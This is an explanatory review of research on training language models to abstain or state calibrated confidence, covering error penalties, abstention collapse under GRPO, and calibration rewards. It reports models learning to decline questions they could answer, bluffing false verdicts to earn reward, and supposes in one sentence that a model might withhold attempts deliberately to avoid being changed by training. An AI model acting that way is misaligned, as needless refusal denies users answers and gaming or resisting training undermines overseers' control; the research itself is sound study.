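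Medical questions were much harder for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, it was right half the time without a penalty. With λ = 1 it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With λ = 5 it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right, and with λ = 10 it declined 99.6% of the questions. Declining almost everything is close to the best available policy at λ = 10, because answering requires 91% confidence and no version of the model was that reliable on the questions it answered. At λ = 100, the value suggested for diagnosis, the best policy for such a model would be to decline every question.

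### Passing a declined question to another model

A system can also use an abstention as a signal to try something else. Mohamadi and colleagues put the MATH versions in a sequence, or cascade. Each problem goes first to the λ = 10 version. If that version abstains, the problem goes to the λ = 5 version, then to λ = 2, 1 and 0, until one version answers.

The full cascade got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, and used an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 version got 91.1% right but used about ten times as many calls. The cascade almost never abstains because its last version almost never does.

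Stopping before the λ = 0 version keeps some abstentions, with 88.5% of problems answered correctly, 6.9% answered wrongly and 4.6% declined. The λ = 1 version alone, with a single call, got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong and declined 6.1%. Trying the three stricter versions first therefore added only 0.9 correct answers and 0.6 errors per hundred problems. Asking the same model again can also turn an abstention into an answer, since its responses vary. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 tries raised the λ = 1 version's correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and its errors from about 3% to 7%.

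These gains are modest because the versions all started from the same model and contain much the same knowledge. Passing a declined question to a larger model or a person is likely to help more, and Mohamadi and colleagues expect handing questions to human experts to be the more valuable use of abstention.

### Varying the reward for abstaining on smaller models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on MedMCQA. They scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the reward for abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

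| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that larger models cope better with rewards for abstaining, but the threshold formula suggests another reading. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to answer everything when the threshold was below its overall accuracy and nothing when it was above. Granite was right about half the time, and the share of questions it declined rose from 7% to 78% as the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen was right about 60% of the time, so the threshold exceeds its accuracy only in the last row. It still answered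 most questions there, which suggests that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree. But the two models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain from reinforcement learning alone. Before training, it answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems. With eight responses per group, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples.

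Supervised preparation is meant to solve this. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples before reinforcement learning, replacing 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know" at random. In another version, they used R-Tuning's method to choose which answers to replace. The preparation did produce abstentions on the mathematics problems, but at a high price:

| Training on mathematics | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
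|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the option to abstain | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Random "I don't know" labels first | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| R-Tuning labels first | 21% | 34% | 44% |

Jha and colleagues report that the random-label version made half as many errors as the untrained model, with accuracy about ten points lower. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it lost 31 points of correct answers and avoided 8 points of errors, or about four correct answers lost for each error avoided. Randomly discarding answers from the second model in the table would have lost only about two. The R-Tuning version avoided almost no errors. Jha and colleagues blame the large share of "I don't know" responses after that fine-tuning, about 60%, and suggest using fewer.

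### Mistakes by the checker

An error penalty also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers in training with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and answered none correctly. Such rules often reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the reference, and under a three-valued reward the model then scores lower than if it had abstained.

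Mathematics has the same problem. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, depending on λ, 10% to 21% of the MATH answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as two commands for typesetting the same fraction. If a checker rejects one correct answer in ten, a problem that the model always solves appears to have a 90% success rate. At λ = 10 the threshold is 90.9%, so the model would score better by declining to answer.

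One of the paper's examples of overconfidence may be a checker's mistake. The question concerns two people's salaries, one 30% higher than the other, and says the higher one rose by 40%. DeepSeek-V3 drafted "I don't know" in its reasoning but then answered 99,076.92, which was marked wrong. That total is correct if the lower salary also rose by 40%.

### What an avoided error costs

The next table compares the correct answers lost to abstention across experiments, with all figures per hundred questions. The last column shows the loss from withholding the unpenalised version's answers at random.

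| Experiment | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Lost per error avoided | Lost per error if declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, Llama 8B, λ = 1 | 4.1 | 40.9 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| MATH, Qwen 4B, λ = 1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.17 | 7.7 |
| MATH, Qwen 4B, λ = 10 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen 1.7B, λ = 1 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen 1.7B, λ = 5 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 |

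If leaving a question unanswered does no harm in itself, the trade is worthwhile for anyone whose λ is above the figure in the fourth column. By this measure, a penalty of 1 gave a favorable trade on CRAG and MATH. On the medical questions, it was only moderately better than declining at random, because the small model was poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The training can reduce errors by improving the model's answers as well as its abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. They took each model before TruthRL training, ranked its answers by a confidence measure, and withheld the least confident ones until it answered as many questions as the TruthRL version. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions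 that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using the best of three confidence measures. TruthRL still made fewer errors because, for every hundred questions answered, training had corrected about five more answers than it had made wrong.

Wei and colleagues attribute their results to the model getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. The comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because the original model already had an equally good signal of what it didn't know. TruthRL did teach the model to act on such a signal by itself, without a separate program to withhold answers.

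### Who should choose λ?

A company that builds a system for one purpose can choose λ based on how harmful errors are in that setting and train the model with it. No single λ suits a general chatbot, because requests for plot ideas and for a child's medicine dose need very different thresholds.

How much the choice of λ matters depends on how good the model is at the task. On MATH, the λ = 1 version scored within 1.3 points per hundred problems of the best version at every penalty from 0 to 5, and fell clearly behind only at a penalty of 10. On the medical questions, the λ = 1 version would score −77 per hundred at a penalty of 5, while the version trained for that penalty would score +1.6.

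Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get all the settings from one model by varying the penalty λ during training and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the prompt gave a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained versions. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall.

Retraining doesn't always give fine control either. The MATH versions changed gradually from one λ to the next, but Granite jumped from answering nearly everything to declining most questions. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

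They recommend training for correct answers only, then withholding answers whose confidence falls below a cut-off, which can differ for each use. At the same share of questions answered, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's but was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. That margin is too small to settle which method makes fewer errors. The method's practical advantage is that a hospital could raise the cut-off without the developer having to train another model. A developer could still use a moderate penalty in training so that the model declines hopeless questions by default, but the hospital is better placed to decide how much a wrong dose should count.

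## Why training needs attempts, and how rewards for abstaining collapse

In training, a model often has to produce many wrong answers before it finds a right one, so penalizing wrong answers also discourages attempts.

A model may solve a mathematics problem only 5% of the time because the solution depends on a substitution it rarely tries. The checker has the final answer but not the method, so it can only grade what the model writes. When a response happens to use the substitution and gets the right answer, GRPO makes that whole response more likely, including the substitution. Until then, training has no success to reinforce, and abstaining can't provide one because an abstention, even a justified one, never contains the substitution.

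If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one success. If the model abstains half the time, each response has a 2.5% chance of being a correct answer, and the chance of at least one success in the group falls to 18%. If the model abstains nine times in ten, the group's chance falls to 4%.

Success, on the other hand, makes further success more likely. When the success rate reaches 10%, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, and at 20%, 83% do.

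The model learns little from failed attempts. Under a binary reward, a lone success in a group of eight gets the same advantage whether the other seven responses are wrong answers or abstentions. Trainers still want attempts that will mostly fail, because nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. If all eight fail, this reward produces no update, so the group wastes only computation.

### How abstention locks in

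Suppose a model gets 30% of a certain type of question right and could learn to get 70% right with practice. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, an attempt now averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. After practice, an attempt would average 0.4. But the reward depends only on the current success rate, so training pushes the model to abstain, and it may never get the practice that would have made answering worthwhile.

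This collapse is hard to reverse. If all eight responses abstain, they score the same, so the group produces no update. If only one response is an attempt, it has a 30% chance of receiving an advantage of +0.875 and a 70% chance of receiving −0.875, so on average the update makes attempts even rarer. In principle, a model could also withhold attempts deliberately to avoid being changed by training.

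### How large a penalty is too large?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried to predict from measurements taken before training whether a model would stop making attempts. For abstention, they start from the usual scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three doesn't affect any advantage, because the group's mean also rises by λ. An abstention then earns λ for certain, while an attempt earns 1 + λ with probability p and nothing otherwise. Attempts pay better when p(1 + λ) > λ, the same condition as the confidence threshold. Solved for the penalty, it becomes

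λ < λ* = p/(1 − p)

Here, though, p is the model's average success rate over the training problems, and the formula is meant to predict the outcome of a whole training run rather than the best choice on one question.

They tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Before reinforcement learning, 70.1% of the model's answers to the training problems were correct, so λ* was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The model abstained 2% of the time before training. The table shows how often it abstained on 500 new problems after 100 training steps.

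| Error penalty | Confidence threshold | Runs | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of λ*) | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 (0.8 × λ*) | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 (1.25 × λ*) | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 (four times λ*) | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on all the problems it had solved in all eight tries before training. A model that applied the 90% threshold to each problem separately would have kept answering many of them. At the penalties below λ*, the model still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been under the threshold. The penalty mainly changed how often the model abstained overall. The run at 2.9 was somewhat more selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest.

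The formula also shows why penalties are risky on hard training problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, λ* is only about 0.05, so the ordinary penalty of 1 is about nineteen times too high. The model may also have a lot to learn from such problems.

### Attempts that improve and attempts that die out

The run at 2.9 was above λ* and should have collapsed, but the model's accuracy when it answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps. From then on, attempting earned a higher average reward than abstaining. At 9.4, accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but the required accuracy was 90%. In the training samples, the model had stopped answering by step 50 in one run and by step 80 in the other.

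Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and attempts disappearing. The model's attempts did get better. In the first run at a penalty of 0.59, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% by step 40, and the model abstained too rarely for this rise to have come from skipping hard problems.

Most of their evidence for the race comes from two other tasks, in which the alternative to an attempt is a false claim instead of an abstention. In the code task, the model labels a Python function "correct" or "buggy". "Correct" always earns a fixed reward, b. "Buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. When the function is buggy, trying to find such an input is therefore the honest response, and answering "correct" is a bluff that still earns b. In the logic task, the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. It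 is rewarded for claiming that the statement follows, even without a proof, but a claim that it doesn't must come with a complete list of everything that does follow. In both tasks, attempts have the higher expected reward when pr/b is above 1. The abstention formula is the case where r = 1 + λ and b = λ.

To test whether improvement determines the outcome, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery a valid attempt was no more likely to be rewarded than an invalid one.

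On the easier version of the logic task, pr/b was set to 0.95, slightly in favour of bluffing. In all four runs with the checker, the share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate of attempts rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised pr/b above 1. When pr/b was set to 0.80, attempts disappeared too early and every run collapsed. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps.

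They also predicted the results for a harder version of the task before its runs finished. At a ratio of 0.92, their model of the race predicted that each of three runs with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and that all three lottery runs would collapse. None of the runs with the checker recovered fully, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest answers, and the lottery runs ended near zero. A prediction made in advance is better evidence than a formula fitted afterwards, but three failures are a weak test of a prediction that success was unlikely.

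### Training on one question changes answers to others

A reward can also affect questions it wasn't meant for. Half the programs in the code task are correct, so "correct" is the right verdict for them. Training on these programs also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this, κ, and the condition for honest answers to become more common at a given step is

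p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ depends on how strongly the correct programs push the model and on how much an update on one kind of program changes its verdicts on the other. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one kind of program changed the two code models' verdicts on the other kind 89% and 99% as much as on the same kind. As a result, in runs at a ratio of 1.25, the share of honest answers on buggy programs first fell to 0% and 7%, although attempts brought more reward from the start. It had recovered to only 39% and 49% when training ended.

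Raising the reward for attempts helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, both models found most of the bugs but also began reporting bugs that didn't exist. The share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

School mathematics has no class of problems for which "I don't know" is the right answer, so κ plays no part there. But updates on one problem could change the model's behaviour on others, which would explain why the harshly penalised model abstained on problems it had always solved. Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure this effect for abstention.

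### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that has stopped giving honest answers may still have the information it needs to give them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works from a model's internal activations. They fitted it to the model for the easier logic task before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

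Given one statement that followed from the rules and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But with its original cut-off, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow. The collapse had shifted the scores of these statements past the cut-off, but the scores still differed from those of statements that did follow. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models were bluffing rather than failing to tell the difference.

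That is a reasonable conclusion for this task. They did not apply the probe to the mathematics models, so it is unknown whether a model that abstains on everything still encodes which problems it could solve. If it does, a developer might restore its answers without retraining it on the mathematics.

### Paying for attempts first

This race is a reason to reward attempts generously at first and reduce the reward later. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training at a ratio where attempts score clearly better than abstaining on average, measuring the model's success rate again, and then lowering the reward to a level at which attempts still score better at the new rate. The principle predates language models, and they note that some earlier classifiers with an option to abstain also began training without that option.

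They tested the schedule on the logic task:

| Training on the logic task | Runs | Lowest honesty at the final ratio | Honesty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier version, ratio 0.95 from the start | 4 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| Easier version, ratio 3 first, then 0.95 | 1 | 89% | 99% |
| Harder version, ratio 0.92 from the start | 3 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Harder version, only valid answers paid first, then 0.92 | 3 | at least 67% | 78–82% |

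(All the ratios use the original model's success rate. On the harder version, the first phase raised that rate from 66% to 77%, so the 0.92 was really 1.07 by the time it applied.)

The benefit seems to come from the model improving in the first phase. When a lottery replaced the checker in that phase on the easier version, the success rate didn't improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut, then recovered to 83%. The three runs on the harder version all started from the same improved model, so they are weaker evidence than three runs of the full schedule would be.

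Nobody has tested this schedule on abstention, but the same arithmetic applies. If practice raises a model's success rate from 70% to 79%, λ* rises from 2.3 to 3.8. A penalty of 3 would be too high at the start of training but acceptable later. A developer would begin with a low penalty and raise it as the model improved.

The generous phase could also train the model to stop abstaining altogether, which would leave GRPO with no abstentions to reinforce when the penalty rises. On the logic task, bluffs reappeared after the cut, reached about 8% of responses and then faded, so the model could still produce both kinds of response. A model won't necessarily keep producing "I don't know", as one experiment in *KARL* shows.

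### Rewards that change with the model's success

*KARL* reports a collapse under the fixed three-valued reward of +1, 0 and −1. When trained on NaturalQuestions, the factual questions used earlier to test TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct quickly began abstaining more and answering fewer questions correctly. With a batch of 64 questions per step, abstention reached 100% and learning stopped. With larger batches, accuracy also fell early in training, but less severely. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse under the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome.

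*KARL* looked for the cause by sampling eight responses to each question from two untrained models. Among the groups of eight that could affect abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, any reward that ranks an abstention above an error makes abstaining more likely. This is appropriate for questions the model can't answer, but it can also lead the model to abstain on questions it could answer or learn to answer.

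Their alternative reward depends on whether any of the eight responses is correct:

| Group of eight | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | – | +1 | −1 |

The aim is for the model to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. However, the number of successes in a group depends on how often the model tries, as well as on what it knows. If a model's attempts at a question succeed 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of including a success. If the model abstains half the time, the chance is 57%, and if it abstains nine times in ten, it is 15%. A question can therefore go from "known" to "unknown" without any change in the model's knowledge, and abstention can still reinforce itself.

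To protect attempts early on, the method has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a binary reward, under which groups of wrong answers and abstentions produce no update, and the other half use the new reward. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward. These are the results for the Llama model on NaturalQuestions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
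| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Binary reward only, then new reward | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Mixed rewards, then new reward (the full method) | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Without the first stage, the new reward did about as well as the fixed one. The extra correct answers came mainly from the mixed stage, so they are evidence for keeping the model attempting answers early in training, but not for the new reward itself. The version that began with only binary rewards got stuck in the opposite way. It stopped abstaining in the first stage and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

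The method also needs hard training questions. When trained on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. When trained on questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time, it did about as well as with the standard mix.

Compared with the fixed reward, the full method gave 7.8 more correct answers per hundred questions and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better for anyone whose λ is below 1.5. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so it is better only below about 0.75. The *KARL* team report a clear win on both models because they rank methods by a "reliability" score:

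(1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

where T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. A model that answers every question wrongly scores 0 on this measure, and so does a model that always abstains. A user who would rather hear "I don't know" than an invented date should not choose between methods by this score.

Pan and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the success rate itself. In their method, TIAR, the success rate p is the share of the group's attempts that are correct. Abstaining avoids an average loss of 1 − p from wrong answers and gives up an average gain of p from correct ones, so they set its reward at

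(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

TIAR's reward for abstaining is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed, and −1 when all succeed. As under the fixed reward, the model should abstain only when p, its chance of answering correctly, is below 50%, because that is when the average reward for an attempt, 2p − 1, is less than the reward for abstaining, 1 − 2p. TIAR pushes more strongly in the same direction, towards abstaining on hard questions and answering easy ones.

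Putting this reward straight into GRPO causes a problem, because a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean and so reduces the advantage of a rare correct answer. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the fixed reward and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions. For example, if a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p is 25% and the adjustment is +0.5. The advantages, after division by the standard deviation, are:

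| Response | Fixed reward | 1 − 2p used as the reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.89 | +1.26 | +1.89 |
| Abstention | +0.38 | +0.63 | +0.88 |
| Wrong answer | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |

The correct answer keeps its full advantage. But if all eight responses abstain, TIAR makes no adjustment, so it can't restore attempts in a model that already always abstains. Pan and colleagues did not observe a collapse into abstention under the fixed reward. They object to that reward because it treats easy and hard questions alike.

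The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. Their main measure, F1, combines how often a model abstained when it should have with how often its abstentions were warranted. TIAR scored higher than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. They also report that TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count combines results from the two models and includes ties. When each model is counted separately, TIAR had the best F1 of all the methods, or tied for it, in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen.

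Each of these results comes from a single run, and runs seem to vary a lot. When Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, the Llama model's accuracy on one set of questions about recent facts was 37%. With multipliers of 0, 0.5 and 1, it was 54%, 56% and 55%. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to a small adjustment destabilising training, but an unlucky run seems at least as likely. Most of the F1 differences between TIAR and the fixed reward in the six categories are under two points, so the same kind of variation could easily explain them.

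### Larger models and standard GRPO

Models collapsed into abstention in both of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs at the highest penalty, in *KARL*, which used a different model and task, and in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle and medical experiments. The exact boundary is much less certain. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and only one run used a penalty just above λ* for abstention. When they ran several seeds near the boundary on the logic task, the outcome sometimes depended on the order of the training data.

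Larger models solve more problems, which raises λ*. By the same formula, a model with a 95% success rate could tolerate a penalty of up to 19. But developers also train stronger models on harder problems, which lowers the success rate again, so size alone doesn't remove the risk. The relevant success rate is the one on the training problems, which a developer can measure before training starts.

The formula may also fail under standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step Bottman and Oblomkov left out. Suppose seven responses abstain and one attempts an answer. With the division, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Bottman and Oblomkov, citing Che and colleagues (2026), note that the division makes the effective penalty 1 when few responses are attempts. A developer who set λ at 9 to require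 90% confidence would get a threshold of 50% in those groups.

For now, a developer using an error penalty should track the share of responses that are attempts and keep a checkpoint from before that share falls. The share might recover on its own, as it did in some of the logic runs, but the maths runs at the highest penalty ended with almost no attempts left to reinforce. Rewards for stated confidence avoid this danger by having the model attempt every question.

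## Attempt every time, report confidence, and decide separately what the user sees

Under an error penalty, the model's choice to answer or decline has to serve both training and the user. The model needs to attempt hard questions in training so that it sometimes finds a right answer to reinforce, but the user needs it to decline when it is probably wrong. In another design, the model answers every question and states a confidence q, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A separate release rule, which can be a line of ordinary code, compares q with a threshold and shows the user either the answer or "I don't know". If asked for a stranger's birthday, the model might write "15 June" with a confidence of 0.003, and the user would see only "I don't know".

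A developer could set the threshold to zero when entering such a model on an accuracy leaderboard and set it higher for users. But the release rule depends on the accuracy of q, so training has to reward an accurate q more than an inflated one.

### Why an honest confidence scores best

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this training RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

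c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts that state probabilities. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so an honest model receives an average reward of p². Reporting any other q lowers that average by the square of the difference between q and p.

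If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 or −0.81, for an average of −0.27. Stating zero earns zero either way, so understating confidence also lowers the average score.

Finding better answers still increases the model's average reward, because p² rises with p. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the average reward from 0.09 to 0.16. This incentive depends on the first c in the formula. If the reward were only the negative squared gap, a model that correctly reported a confidence of 0.3 would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

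A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one of many proper rules. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Adding c to the logarithmic score doesn't work as well. At p = 0.3, an honest model would average 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 (using natural logarithms), so it would again do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence, which scores 0. The same is true of any question it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper rule can reward both accuracy and honesty if its penalties are bounded, as those of the Brier score are.

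### From a confidence to a decision

With a release threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to an error penalty of 3, the user would not see the answer with 0.3 confidence but would see one with 0.8. If the stated confidences are accurate, at least 75% of the answers that users see will be right. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, so the same model could give a novelist every plot idea and a hospital only the doses it is at least 98% sure of.

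The Brier reward already allows for users with different thresholds, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, where t is the user's threshold, so answering is worthwhile when confidence is above t. Then they average over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the model gives a wrong answer with confidence q, users with thresholds below q see it, which contributes −q to the average. The other users see an abstention, which contributes q − q². The total is −q², which matches the Brier reward for a wrong answer. A similar sum for a right answer gives 1 − (1 − q)², which also matches.

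Without training of this kind, stated confidence is often too high to use. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026), which proposes another reward of this type, reports a calibration error of 0.318, or about 32 percentage points, in the measurements that motivated its design. Many of the wrong answers had confidences above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 would have released them.

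### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses to each question. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. They trained one version of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither, so different questions warranted different levels of confidence.

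The table compares this version with a model trained on a binary reward and asked afterwards for its confidence. It also includes the binary-reward model paired with a classifier, a second model of the same size that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | Ranking | Six other tests: correct | Calibration error | Ranking |
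|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Binary reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than one point of accuracy. On the other tests, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error, while the binary reward increased it.

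The ranking figures are less impressive, but they matter just as much to a release rule. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 0.62 for every answer would have no calibration error, but a threshold of 0.75 would hide every answer. In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the binary reward, and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also had a calibration error of 0.10, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

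Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than the written analysis. RLCR's calibration error was 0.09 without the analysis, while the binary-reward model's was 0.34 even with it. Leaving out the analysis also shortened RLCR's average response from 249 tokens to 113.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

RLCR lost more accuracy in other experiments. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model trained with a binary reward solved 40.0% of them and the RLCR model solved 32.8%, a difference of about two problems. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the difference was only 0.9 points (57.4% and 56.5%). But the binary-reward model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence.

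Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. They prove, under some assumptions, that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration.

The reward formula suggests another possible cause. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and accurately reports a confidence of 0.05, a success scores only 0.1 more than a failure, compared with 1 more under a binary reward. So rare successes get the weakest reinforcement, even though they are the most important to reinforce. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely correct this, but Damani and colleagues left it out.

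A remedy for both problems is to score the two parts of the response separately. Ma and colleagues' method gives the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage that depends only on correctness, and gives the confidence tokens one that depends on how close the stated number is to a target. The target combines the response's own correctness with the success rate of its group. This version averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five tests, about the same as ordinary training, and had a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR (0.128 compared with 0.139). Without separate scoring, but with the rest of the method unchanged, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled.

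*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) completely separates answering from reporting confidence. The model first writes its answer, which becomes part of the prompt. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and training rewards only that number. The reward uses the logarithmic score, which is safe here because the model can't raise its reward by changing the answer.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions from TriviaQA. Before training, the model gave most answers a confidence of 8 or more. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its ranking figure from 59% to 86%, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations also had a calibration error of 0.02, but its ranking figure was lower, at 82%.

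This kind of training can't improve the answers, so a developer would have to train for accuracy first. The result resembles the approach Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommended for withholding answers after ordinary training, except that here the model's output includes its confidence.

### Choosing which answers to release

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested four ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B should answer. One stated the confidence threshold in the prompt, and another used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. The other two left the answering model unchanged and decided afterwards whether to release each answer.

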